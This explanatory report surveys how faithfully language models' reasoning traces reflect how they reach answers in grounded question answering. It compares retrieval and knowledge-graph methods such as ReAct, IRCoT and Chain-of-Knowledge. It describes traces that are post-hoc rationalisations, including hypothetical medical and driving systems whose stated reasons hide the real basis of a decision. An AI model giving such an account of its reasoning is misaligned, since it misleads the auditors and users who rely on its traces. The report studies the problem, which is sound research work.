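# Faithfulness of reasoning traces in knowledge-grounded question answering

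## What is a grounded reasoning trace, and when is it faithful?

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Research papers mostly call it a chain of thought. It tends to be a few sentences that each state a fact or draw an inference. Grounding means giving the model outside evidence to reason from, such as passages from Wikipedia or facts from a database. A grounded reasoning trace is one that the model writes with such evidence in its input.

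People read these traces for two purposes. Some want to check whether the answer is right, so they use the trace as a list of claims to look up. Others want to know how the system reached the answer, because they have to repair the system or predict what it will do with the next question. A trace can serve the first purpose well and the second not at all. "Faithfulness", in its main technical sense, is the property the second group needs. The literature on grounded question answering also uses the word in several other senses, which are easy to confuse.

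### How a model writes a trace, and where its facts come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, and the system picks one, appends it and repeats. To obtain a trace, a user can show the model worked examples in which reasoning stands between question and answer, or add an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Developers also train models to write traces unprompted. In each case, the model generates the trace and the answer by the same procedure. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting yields the two as one continuous string, with no constraint tying the answer to the reasoning before it.

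Given a question q and evidence d in the prompt, the model draws a trace t from P(t | q, d) and then an answer a from P(a | q, d, t). The trace can affect the answer because it is one of the inputs. But the model can also take a shortcut, computing the answer directly from q and d without using t.

The facts in a trace can come from two sources. One is parametric memory, the factual content that training has left in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Parametric memory is large but hard to inspect, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Knowledge*, note that it remains difficult to update or control. When it fails, the model usually still produces a fluent sentence with a wrong fact in it, called a hallucination.

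The other origin is the supplied evidence. In text retrieval, the system turns the question into a search query, retrieves matching passages, and adds them to the prompt. Some newer systems search repeatedly while they reason. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of one of these, Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. Its transcript consists of labelled blocks: thinking, a search query, the returned passages, more thinking, and so on until an answer block. The reasoning trace is therefore spread over several thinking blocks, with retrieved evidence between them.

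A knowledge graph supplies evidence in a stricter form, storing each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Souleymane Sané, child, Leroy Sané). A query specifies two of the three parts to retrieve the missing one. Li and colleagues' system sends such queries to Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and converts the result into a sentence for the model to read. They observe that text search often returns irrelevant or redundant material, whereas a structured source returns the fact itself. However, a graph's coverage is limited because it can only return triples that someone has entered.

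Grounding matters most for multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. This report uses an example from Li and colleagues throughout: "What year was the Argentine actor who directed El Tio Disparate born?" The first hop finds the film's director, and the second finds the director's birth year. The second lookup requires the director's name, so it has to wait for the first.

In Li and colleagues' demonstration, the model's first trace, written without evidence, wrongly named the film's director as Fernando Birri, an Argentine film-maker born in 1925. Retrieved evidence then led the system to replace him with the actual director, Palito Ortega, a singer and actor born in 1941 who also starred in the film. The order of the repair matters because, if the system had looked up evidence for each step of the original trace separately, it could have confirmed Birri's birth year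 from a reliable source and still got the question wrong.

### Process faithfulness and plausibility

The standard account of faithfulness predates chain-of-thought prompting. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define an explanation as faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Their definition applies to explanations of language-processing models in general, such as heat maps that mark which input words mattered to a decision. Lyu and colleagues applied the definition to reasoning traces, calling a trace faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its final answer. This is process faithfulness, or faithfulness for short. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) frames the same question as whether the model followed the written steps or reached the answer another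 way.

Unlike a heat map, which comes after the decision and can only describe it, a trace comes before the answer and enters into its computation, so it can be part of the process it describes. Whether it is in a given case is an empirical question. If the text merely justifies an answer reached in another way, the trace is a post-hoc rationalisation.

Jacovi and Goldberg's main concern was to separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. They describe a system whose developers train an extra component to explain the model's decisions, using explanations written by people. The component learns to sound like a person explaining a decision, but nothing trains it to give the model's actual reasons. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will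 reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge would arguably be better off without it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words, and their performance would improve, although the highlighting has no connection to how the model made its decisions.

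The same argument seems to apply to automatic graders. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for the faithfulness of individual traces, includes a prompt for a language model to act as an auditor and judge, from the problem, the trace and the answer, whether the trace reflects the process that led to the answer. Some kinds of unfaithfulness leave signs in the text, such as an abrupt jump in the logic. A smooth rationalisation may leave none, in which case a grader that reads only the text can't detect it any more than a human reader can.

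### What would have to be true of the process

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that a model's "reasoning process" is hard to define. They found no agreed formal definition, only three assumptions that existing tests rely on. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third, which they decline to endorse, is that the parts of an input contribute to the decision independently of one another, so a tester can delete the supposedly important parts and see whether the decision changes.

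In the running example, two models can both answer 1941, one by reading a retrieved page and the other from parametric memory. The first assumption therefore fails on that single question. It could only hold over the whole range of inputs, where the two models would eventually give different answers, for example on a question for which the page and the memory disagree.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training* (2026), a study built on synthetic experiments, gives a sharper formulation for questions with two hops. Let e₁ be the film, e₂ the director and e₃ the birth year. Let f₂ be the true mapping from a director to a birth year, and f the true mapping from a film straight to the birth year of its director. Finally, let M(e₁, e₂) be the year that the model gives when the question mentions film e₁ and the trace names director e₂. The model reasons stepwise if

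M(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for every e₁ and e₂,

and it reasons by skipping the step if

M(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁) for every e₁ and e₂.

Suppose someone edits the trace to name Birri. A stepwise model answers 1925 because it works from the name in the trace, while a step-skipping model answers 1941 whatever the name. The models differ in how they respond to traces they did not write, but left alone, both may write "Ortega, 1941". The study likewise concludes that even a fully consistent chain does not show whether a model reasoned step by step or explained its answer afterward.

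Both conditions describe perfect cases, which hold for all inputs with probability 1, and real models presumably fall somewhere between them. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for such a graded view. An explanation approximates a process and therefore loses information, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which the two diverge. If one counterexample were enough to disqualify a method, every method would fail and the test would be useless. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed asking instead whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular use. The degree of faithfulness might vary by model and task, or across regions of the input space. The second kind of variation seems more relevant to grounded question answering, because a model could depend on its trace for an obscure film, about which it has memorised nothing, and bypass the trace for a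 famous one.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree because a model's computation can be hard to put into words. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cites an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The analysis found features that act like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, working alongside features that carry out addition. No short sequence of sentences maps neatly onto this process. Barez and colleagues therefore ask that the trace disclose the causally relevant factors, which can at least be attempted in English, rather than match the computation one to one. Later work turns such demands into formal conditions of sufficiency, completeness and necessity.

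### Factuality, groundedness and trace-answer consistency

Three other properties are easier to check than faithfulness, and papers often report one of them in its place.

A trace is factual if its claims are true of the world. A single trace can contain both a false claim, such as "Fernando Birri directed *El Tío Disparate*", and a true one, such as "Fernando Birri was born in 1925". In practice, a checker usually compares the claims with a reference source. *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines factuality as the degree to which the triples in a trace match a knowledge base. Its method is different from Li and colleagues' method of the same name. The paper explicitly assumes that the knowledge base is correct and up to date. Where it is not, the score measures only agreement with the knowledge base.

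A trace is grounded when the supplied evidence supports its claims, whether or not that evidence is true. The same sentence can therefore be grounded in one prompt and ungrounded in another. If the search tool returns three pages about Argentine cinema that never mention *El Tío Disparate*, a trace that correctly names Palito Ortega is factual but ungrounded. The model may have recalled the fact from parametric memory or guessed.

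Trace-answer consistency means that the final answer follows from the trace. Lyu and colleagues give an example from an arithmetic benchmark where this fails. John has 13 Lego sets, sells some at $15 each, buys 8 video games at $20 each and has $5 left. The question is how many sets he still has, and the correct answer is 2. The model's trace calculates $195 from selling all 13 sets, then $160 spent, then a total of $200. The model then gives the answer as 0, a number that appears nowhere in the trace.

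Lyu and colleagues present this as a case of unfaithfulness, and it is at least strong evidence of it. Either the model reached the answer some other way, or it used the trace and then made a final inference that the trace does not show. In both cases the trace omits something that produced the answer. But a trace isn't necessarily faithful just because the answer follows from it. Zero follows from many possible traces, and a model that had chosen zero at the outset could write any of them.

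Measurements on real systems show that correct answers guarantee little about the traces behind them. Zhou and colleagues evaluated two versions of Search-R1 on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. The two versions matched the reference answer exactly about equally often, on 48.0% and 48.8% of questions. A string-matching check found the key content of the answer in the last thinking block 80.8% of the time for the first version and 3.2% of the time for the second. A reader would rarely find the second version's answers there, but the check does not show where those answers came from.

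### Four traces for one question

Short traces for the running example, invented for the purpose, show how the properties separate.

Suppose a model with no documents writes: "Fernando Birri directed *El Tío Disparate*. Birri was born in 1925. The answer is 1925." The trace names the wrong director, and no evidence supports it. It is still faithful if the model worked stepwise, so that a different name in the first sentence would have produced a different year. In that case, the trace records how the model went wrong, so anyone who wants to fix the error can see where it occurred.

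Now suppose a model receives two correct pages, one on the film and one on Ortega. It writes: "The page on the film credits Palito Ortega as director. Ortega was born in 1941. The answer is 1941." Every sentence is true and supported by the pages. But if the model already had the association between the film and the year in parametric memory, and that memory alone produced the answer, then the trace is a post-hoc rationalisation.

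Suppose next that the retrieved page on the film wrongly credits Birri, while a second page gives his birth year correctly. The model reads both pages and writes exactly what the first model wrote, ending in 1925. The trace is now fully grounded, but it is still false. It is still faithful if the pages led the model to its answer through the steps it wrote.

The last trace reads: "Palito Ortega directed *El Tío Disparate*. Ortega was born in 1941. The answer is 1925." The model had the same correct pages as in the second case. Both steps are true and supported, but the answer does not follow from them. The trace omits whatever produced 1925, perhaps an association between Argentine directors and Birri.

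| Trace | Factuality | Groundedness | Trace-answer consistency | Process faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birri, recalled without documents; answer 1925 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ortega, from correct pages; memory alone produced the answer 1941 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Birri, from a page that is wrong; answer 1925 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ortega, from correct pages; answer 1925 | yes | yes | no | no |

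Anyone with the documents and a reliable reference can fill in the first three columns. Except in the final row, the entries in the last column depend on what the examples stipulate about the process, so a reader could not work them out by reading alone. For example, the first and third traces are worded identically, and the second could equally have come from a model that took each step from the pages, in which case its last entry would be "yes". The first three traces are about equally plausible to someone who has never heard of the film.

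In the second case, a model that could have given the same answer from memory did not necessarily do so this time. It might be able to reach 1941 either way and use the documents whenever it has them, or use both at once. If a test removes the documents and the answer stays the same, this shows that the documents were not needed, but it doesn't quite show that they were not used, which is what calling the trace unfaithful would require. For many practical purposes, finding that the documents were not needed is worrying enough.

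### Why an auditor should care

People audit an answer to find out what to correct, and each row of the table calls for a different correction. In the first case, the model needs evidence it did not have. If the page is wrong, it has to be replaced, and retraining the model that read it accurately would waste effort. In the fourth trace, the final answer does not match the reasoning before it, which points to a problem in the last step of generation. A careful reader or a simple automatic check can catch this mismatch.

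An auditor would find nothing wrong with the second trace, because its answer is right and its sources are in order. The problem appears when the facts change. Li and colleagues mention that grounding makes information easier to update. An organisation that edits a document therefore expects the system's answers to change with it. If the system was answering from memory all along, the edit may change what the trace cites but leave the answer as it was. An auditor could have checked a thousand such traces, found each one accurate and well supported, and had no warning of this.

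Barez and colleagues describe the same danger in settings with more at stake. A medical model might give sound clinical reasons for a recommendation that it actually based on a spurious correlation in its training data. A self-driving car might register a cyclist, classify it as a static sign and then report no obstacles ahead, which would lead engineers to debug the wrong fault. These cases are hypothetical, but some researchers do treat traces as explanations. Of the 1,000 recent papers building on chain-of-thought reasoning that Barez and colleagues sampled, 244 also presented the trace as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). These subsamples are small, and the count covers what researchers claim in print, which may differ from what hospitals or car makers do.

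### What "faithful" means in different papers

Interpretability researchers generally follow Jacovi and Goldberg, though they disagree on whether a faithful trace must also be correct. The grading prompt in *FaithCoT-Bench* allows a trace with a mistaken step to count as faithful, on the grounds that it truthfully represents flawed but genuine reasoning. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace both to be procedurally sound and to reflect the decision process accurately. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training* likewise reserves "perfectly faithful" for a model that reasons stepwise and gets the first step right.

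The stricter standard classes the trace that recalled Birri from memory as unfaithful. That seems unhelpful for diagnostic work, because it groups an accurate record of an error with a made-up explanation. It also conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's own guidelines. They say that evaluators should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones, and they advise against judging faithfulness by whether the answers are correct.

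In research on text generation, including summarisation and translation, "faithful" means true to a source text, or grounded. Lyu and colleagues point out in a footnote that the standard of comparison there is an explicit document, whereas in interpretability it is the model's underlying mechanism, which is usually opaque. Much work on retrieval uses the text-generation sense, sometimes under the name "contextual faithfulness". Zhou and colleagues use the word for three links in a search transcript: whether each search query follows from the thinking before it, whether the thinking uses the retrieved information properly, and whether the last thinking block supports the answer. The second is close to groundedness, and the third is trace-answer consistency. All three compare one piece of text with another, so a system could score perfectly on them and still reach its answers by a shortcut.

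"Faithful" has a different sense in papers on methods that use a conventional program for the final step. In *Logic-LM* (2023), the language model translates a logic problem into a formal language and a deterministic solver computes the answer. The paper describes the reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful if the translation is correct. Lyu and colleagues' own method works similarly and extends to multi-hop questions. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes down the densities of a pear (about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre) and water (1), then turns both into statements in Datalog, a logic programming language. An interpreter compares the numbers and returns "No".

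The answer does come from executing the program, but the guarantee covers only that step. The density of a pear came from parametric memory, and if the model had written 1.6, the solver would have returned "Yes". It is still unclear why the model wrote the number it did; it could in principle have favoured an answer first and chosen a density to fit. Lyu and colleagues also note that in their main experiments nothing forces the readable comments in the program to agree with the code that the solver runs. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim and test it like any other therefore applies here.

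Wang and colleagues, citing Jacovi and Goldberg, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately expresses the model's reasoning process, but their score measures how similar the written explanation is to the question, the evidence triples and the answer strung together. They compute this similarity with a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into vectors so that a program can compare meanings. An explanation that mentions Ortega, the film and 1941 would presumably score well against triples that mention the same things, and it would get the same score whether the year came from the triples or from the model's memory.

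## How do prompting methods bring retrieved text into the reasoning?

A model with retrieved text in its prompt can use that text in the trace, the answer, both or neither. This depends partly on the software that runs the searches and assembles the prompt for the answer. Four methods from 2022 and 2023 established patterns that today's search models still follow. ReAct and IRCoT search while the model is reasoning. Verify-and-Edit and the Chain-of-Knowledge framework of Li and colleagues let the model finish a trace from memory and then repair it with retrieved facts. All four prompt the model with worked examples that show it what to write.

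### Searching while reasoning

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompts PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with six hand-written examples of answering a question using Wikipedia. Each example alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is free text. An action is one of three commands: search for a page by name, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. An observation is what Wikipedia returns. A search returns the first five sentences of the page, or five similar titles if no page has that name.

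In the running example, the model might first write that it needs to find the director of *El Tío Disparate* and then his birth year. It searches for the film and finds that Palito Ortega directed it. It writes this in a second thought, searches for Ortega, reads that he was born in 1941, and issues the finish command with that year. Yao and colleagues made the search tool weak on purpose, to force the model to retrieve through explicit reasoning. The tool finds pages mainly by exact name, so the model can't open Ortega's page until it has produced his name.

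The name has to appear in a search command, however, and not necessarily in a thought. A thought has no effect on Wikipedia. If cₜ is everything in the transcript so far and âₜ is a new thought, then the thought's only effect is to lengthen the transcript:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

The model chooses each command, and then its final answer, from the question and all the thoughts, commands and observations so far. It could take 1941 from the last observation without using any of the thoughts it had written.

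To see what the thoughts contributed, Yao and colleagues removed them from the worked examples, so that the model went straight from each observation to the next command. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, the exact-match score (the share of answers identical to the reference answer) fell from 27.4% to 25.7%. Most of the system's success on this benchmark therefore didn't depend on thoughts, although the two versions may have succeeded on different questions, and the model may still have used thoughts it didn't need.

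Thoughts made a larger difference in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, where the best success rate was 71% with them and 45% without. The reason is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on such tasks to how closely the worked examples resemble the task. It found that neither interleaving reasoning with action nor the content of the reasoning explained the results, and that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could reduce performance. These are planning tasks, so the finding may not apply to question answering.

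Yao and colleagues claimed that people could inspect the thoughts to understand the basis of the model's decisions. They also reported that a person can correct what the model does next by editing a thought partway through, which suggests that thoughts can influence later actions. The transcript is a reliable record of the searches because software ran each command and logged the result, but it doesn't show which parts of the text the model used when it wrote the answer.

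*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) introduced IRCoT, which uses the model's reasoning as search queries, so the model writes no separate search commands. The system first searches with the question itself and retrieves a few paragraphs. The model reads them and writes a sentence of reasoning, and the system discards anything after that sentence. The system then searches with the sentence, adds the new paragraphs to the old ones, and has the model write another sentence. The loop ends when a sentence contains "answer is:" or after eight steps, and the system keeps at most 15 paragraphs in total.

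In the running example, the question should retrieve the page on the film. The model can then write "*El Tío Disparate* was directed by Palito Ortega". Searching with this sentence leads to Ortega's page because it contains his name, which is missing from the question. Across four benchmarks, IRCoT with GPT-3 found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search with the question did. Even sentences from a model with only 0.2 billion parameters improved the search.

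But this trace is left out of the final prompt, which gives the question and the collected paragraphs to a separate step called the reader. When GPT-3 is the reader, it writes a new trace and then answers. Flan-T5, a smaller model, answers without a trace. The search loop's trace can therefore affect the answer only by determining which paragraphs the reader gets. That trace could conclude that the answer is 1925 while the reader answers 1941, and nothing in the system would reconcile the two. A developer who showed users the search loop's trace as an explanation of the answer would be showing them text that the reader never received.

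Khot and colleagues added the reader because answers taken straight from the loop usually scored worse. On MuSiQue, another multi-hop benchmark, GPT-3 reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 36.5 with the reader and 31.5 without it. The effect of the reader's own trace seems to depend on the benchmark. On HotpotQA, GPT-3 scored 60.7 when it wrote a trace and 60.6 when it answered directly, but on 2WikiMultihopQA the scores were 68.0 and 63.5. Flan-T5 scored higher on HotpotQA without a trace (59.1) than with one (52.0).

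A model can also answer some questions without the retrieved evidence. On a fourth benchmark, IIRC, IRCoT found 21 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did, but GPT-3's answers did not improve. It scored 49.9 with those paragraphs and 52.1 with no retrieval. Khot and colleagues think GPT-3 probably knew the relevant facts already. If so, some of these answers may have come from memory even where the trace was fully grounded.

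### Repairing a finished trace

*Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) first has the model write five reasoning traces without documents, each with an answer and with some randomness in word choice. If at least three answers agree, the system keeps that answer and retrieves nothing. Otherwise, it takes the trace behind the most common answer and goes through it sentence by sentence.

For each sentence in the reasoning trace, the model writes a checking question, and the system retrieves text that might answer it. The model answers the question from that text, and its answer replaces the sentence. After the last sentence, the model receives the original question with the edited trace and answers again.

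The wording of the checking question affects what is retrieved. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a trace wrongly identifies the US president born on 4 August 1961 as John Kennedy. A search for Kennedy's birthday would return information about the wrong man, so the prompt steers the model to ask which president was born on that date. For the trace that named Birri, a good first checking question would be "Who directed *El Tío Disparate*?", and the retrieved answer would put Ortega's name in the first sentence.

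The Chain-of-Knowledge framework also checks for agreement first, sampling five answers and searching only if fewer than half agree. The model classifies the question as factual, medical, physical, biological or a mixture of these, which determines the sources the system consults. A query generator then writes a query to suit each source, such as a plain sentence for Wikipedia or a formal query for Wikidata. The model uses the results to rewrite the first step of the trace.

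Unlike Verify-and-Edit, the method then discards the original second step. The model writes a new one from the question and the corrected first step, and the system looks up evidence for it. In the running example, once the first step names Ortega, the model's next sentence is about Ortega's birth year, and the system never checks the old sentence about Birri. When the chain is complete, the model answers from the question and the corrected steps.

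| Method | What the model reads when it writes the final answer | How the trace can affect that answer |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | question, thoughts, commands, search results | directly, and through the searches it leads to |
| IRCoT | question, collected paragraphs, and with GPT-3 a new trace | the first trace only through the choice of paragraphs; the new trace directly |
| Verify-and-Edit, after editing | question, edited trace | directly |
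| Chain-of-Knowledge framework, after correction | question, corrected steps | directly |

IRCoT gives its reader the retrieved documents but not the trace that found them. Verify-and-Edit and the Chain-of-Knowledge framework instead include the trace in the final prompt and leave out the documents, so retrieved facts can reach the answer only through the trace. In all four methods, however, the final prompt also includes the question, which the model could answer from its parametric memory without using the trace.

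A human study by Li and colleagues suggests that models sometimes fail to use a corrected trace. Two volunteers compared the framework's traces with uncorrected ones for 100 outputs, half of which had ended in wrong answers. Among the wrong answers, they judged the framework's trace more factual 44% of the time. In 73% of those cases, they thought the better trace should have led to a better answer. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to faulty reasoning, but the model may also have answered from memory despite the corrected steps, and the study can't distinguish the two explanations. The sample is small, and the volunteers agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

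When the sampled answers agree, the two repair methods consult no source, so the trace is not based on any supplied evidence. The vote settles the answer, and the displayed trace is only one of several that reached it. Five samples might all answer 1941 but name different directors in their reasoning, and a reader shown one trace would not know that the others differed.

### How an early mistake spreads

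Error propagation occurs when a step carries over a mistake from an earlier one. If a system checks each step of the Birri trace separately, it could produce "Palito Ortega directed *El Tío Disparate*. Fernando Birri was born in 1925." Both sentences are true and a document supports each, so the trace would pass a claim-by-claim check. But the two facts no longer connect, so no answer to the question follows from them.

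Li and colleagues used HotpotQA to compare correcting reasoning steps in parallel with correcting them in order. ChatGPT's exact match score was 29.9% without correction, 31.2% when their framework corrected all the steps in parallel, and 34.1% when it corrected them in order. More than two thirds of the improvement came from correcting the steps in order. Verify-and-Edit, which also treats the steps independently, scored 31.8% in the same comparison.

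The scores also suggest some process faithfulness. The final prompt contains no documents, so the additional correct answers presumably came through the corrected trace, which the model must then have used on at least some questions. The size of the effect is less certain. The ablation used three worked examples in the prompt, but with six, uncorrected reasoning scored 34.4% and the full framework 35.4%, a gain of only one percentage point from all corrections combined.

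Methods that search as they go have a different weakness, because a mistake stays in the text the model continues from. Li and colleagues criticize ReAct for this. When Yao and colleagues examined 50 of ReAct's wrong answers on HotpotQA, they often found a similar problem, in which the model was stuck in a loop repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Reasoning errors, which include these loops, made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning without search. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering.

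In IRCoT, a wrong sentence in the reasoning becomes a wrong search query. If the model writes that Birri directed the film, the next search will return pages about Birri. The separate reader offers some protection because it starts afresh, and the collected pages probably still include the one on the film. It can find Ortega's name there, but it may have no page that gives his birth year. Discarding the first trace makes the answer harder to explain but keeps some of the trace's mistakes out of it.

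### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Verify-and-Edit and the Chain-of-Knowledge framework both treat disagreement among sampled answers as a sign of error. Yao and colleagues had already tried a similar approach, sampling 21 answers and switching to ReAct when the most common one had fewer than half the votes. This raised exact match on HotpotQA from 27.4% with ReAct alone to 34.2%, though voting without any search reached 33.4%.

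Such a gate could plausibly work because a model with only a vague association between a film and its director may produce different names after small random differences in wording. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption on difficult HotpotQA questions and found that most wrong answers had low agreement, while correct answers tended to have high agreement.

The threshold doesn't transfer well between tasks, however. In the FEVER benchmark, the model classifies claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. With only three possible answers, five samples nearly always produce a majority, so Li and colleagues had to change the rule to trigger corrections whenever fewer than four of the five agreed.

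A more serious limitation is that the gate does not use the retrieved documents. It estimates the spread of P(a | q), the model's distribution over answers given only the question. It can therefore detect when the model's memory is uncertain, but not when that memory disagrees with the documents.

*Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested the disagreement gate on knowledge editing, which means updating the facts a language model works from without retraining it. The test set, MQuAKE-CF-3k, contains multi-hop questions whose answers depend on one to four changed facts. One change, for example, makes Maurice Maeterlinck the author of *Harry Potter*. Every question therefore calls for a correction, but the gate, which relies on disagreement between the model's samples, triggered one in only 37% of cases. The model was often confident in the outdated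 fact, so its samples agreed. A check that compared the trace with the stored changes triggered corrections in 95% of cases.

These figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, and the test is hard for the gate because its changes are fictional, so nothing in the model's training contradicted the old answers. The gate probably catches a larger share of errors on ordinary questions, where they more often come from patchy knowledge. But the test does resemble the case of the organisation that edits a document. In both, if all five samples still give the old answer, the system never retrieves the new document.

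The competing method, EditCoT, looks for conflicts in every trace. The model first answers the question and then writes a trace to justify its answer, so the initial trace is a post-hoc rationalisation by design, but each step can still serve as a search query. When the system finds a relevant change, the model classifies it as contradicting the trace, supporting it or unrelated to it. If the change contradicts the trace, a second model, trained for this task, rewrites the whole trace and the search begins again. The original model then answers from the revised trace, with an instruction to pay more attention to it because it often conflicts with what the model learned in training. The need for this instruction suggests that models do not reliably follow every trace in their prompt.

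Detecting a conflict is easier than resolving it. With Llama-3-8B, EditCoT got only 35.4% of the MQuAKE-CF-3k cases right, even though a case counts as correct if the model correctly answers any one of three versions of the question. Checking every trace can also introduce errors into correct ones. In one example from Wang and colleagues, EditCoT had correctly updated a trace to place John Farrell at the football club FC Groningen. The retriever then returned an unrelated entry about another club and baseball, the model classified it as a contradiction, and the editor made the trace wrong. The disagreement gate would have avoided some edits of this kind, because it doesn't edit answers on which most samples agree.

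### Prompted retrieval since 2025

The ReAct loop remains in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which applies language models to industrial 3D printing, describes the same cycle of thoughts, tool calls and observations. It also repeats the original interpretability claim, stating that the visible reasoning shows the mechanisms behind the final answer. The HotpotQA ablation gives little support for that claim, since the system reached most of its score without generating any thoughts.

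Search-R1 and similar models produce transcripts in much the same format, but they learn when to search by reinforcement learning instead of copying examples in a prompt. Yao and colleagues had earlier tried training instead of prompting, using 3,000 ReAct transcripts to train smaller versions of PaLM. They selected transcripts with correct answers, regardless of whether the thoughts had contributed to those answers. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter version outperformed every prompting method they had tried on the 62-billion-parameter version.

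Some recent prompting work focuses more on the quality of the evidence and how the trace links to it. *Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026) describes a system for biomedical questions that rewrites the query, then uses a second model to reorder the retrieved passages by relevance. The language model writes a rationale that ties each part of its claim to a specific span of the evidence. A verification step sorts the support for these claims into eight categories, which separate explicit support from support that a reader has to infer. With Llama-3-8B, the system correctly answered 89.1% of the yes/no questions in the BioASQ benchmark and 73.0% of those in PubMedQA. Writing the rationale improved accuracy over ordinary retrieval.

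Links to specific spans are easier to audit than ReAct's free-form thoughts because an auditor can go straight to the relevant words in the source. However, the "faithfulness" that Khan and colleagues verify is groundedness, so their check does not establish whether the evidence produced the answer.

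## How do knowledge graphs tie reasoning steps to stored facts?

When a claim is linked to a span of text, a reader still has to decide whether the span supports it. With a knowledge graph, a program can check the claim by looking it up. If a reasoning step has the form (*El Tío Disparate*, director, Fernando Birri), the program can search the graph for that triple and find that it isn't there. When a step is written as an ordinary sentence, the program first has to work out which triple it expresses.

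Systems tie reasoning to the graph at different stages. Some let the model write its reasoning as triples and check them afterwards. Others retrieve facts along a planned path, block the model from writing any path that the graph doesn't contain, or get the answer from a database query. Process faithfulness depends on how much of the process leading to the answer uses the graph. In most of these systems, a language model still writes the final answer without constraint.

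### Writing the evidence as triples

Wang and colleagues' Chain-of-Knowledge prompting (distinct from Li and colleagues' framework of the same name) has the model list evidence triples, then explain them in ordinary sentences called "explanation hints", and then give the answer. For the running example, the model might write (*El Tío Disparate*, director, Palito Ortega) and (Palito Ortega, year of birth, 1941), then a sentence or two connecting them, and finally the answer, 1941.

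The model learns this format from worked examples in the prompt. To build these examples, Wang and colleagues chose questions at random and had a language model write an explanation for each. They then retrieved candidate triples from a knowledge base that covers dictionary entries, common sense, entities, events, scripts and causes. Five annotators used the candidates to write the final triples.

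In the first round on a new question, however, the model retrieves nothing. It writes its triples from parametric memory, so they look like database entries but do not come from a database. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether the sentence "Derrick White backhanded a shot" is plausible. An ordinary chain of thought misidentified White, a basketball player, as a hockey player. A model with the same wrong association could just as easily write the triple (Derrick White, sport, ice hockey), which would make the mistake easier to find but would not prevent it.

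### The two-part check and the second attempt

After the model answers, a program computes a reliability score in two parts. The first part rates each triple. A triple in the knowledge base scores 1. A missing triple may still be true, since no knowledge base is complete, so the program estimates its plausibility with TransR, a model that represents entities and relations as vectors. TransR learns to place the subject of a true triple, shifted by its relation, close to the object. A smaller distance means a more plausible triple, so the distance must be inverted and rescaled before it is included in an average where higher is better.

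Such an estimate will sometimes be too high for false claims. For example, a model that has learned general patterns about who directs Argentine films might well rate Birri a likely director of this one.

The second part is the text similarity described earlier, between the explanation and a string made of the question, the triples and the answer. The program combines the two:

C = γ × (mean triple score) + (1 − γ) × (text similarity).

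The weight γ is 0.5 by default. Suppose the model has written one true triple and one false one, scoring 1 and 0, and that the similarity is 0.8. The mean triple score is 0.5, so

C = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

If C reaches a threshold θ, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise the program finds the triples that individually score below θ, adds the corresponding correct triples from the knowledge base to the prompt, and has the model try again. This repeats until C reaches θ or a fixed number of rounds runs out. If C never reaches θ, the system keeps the answer from the round with the highest C.

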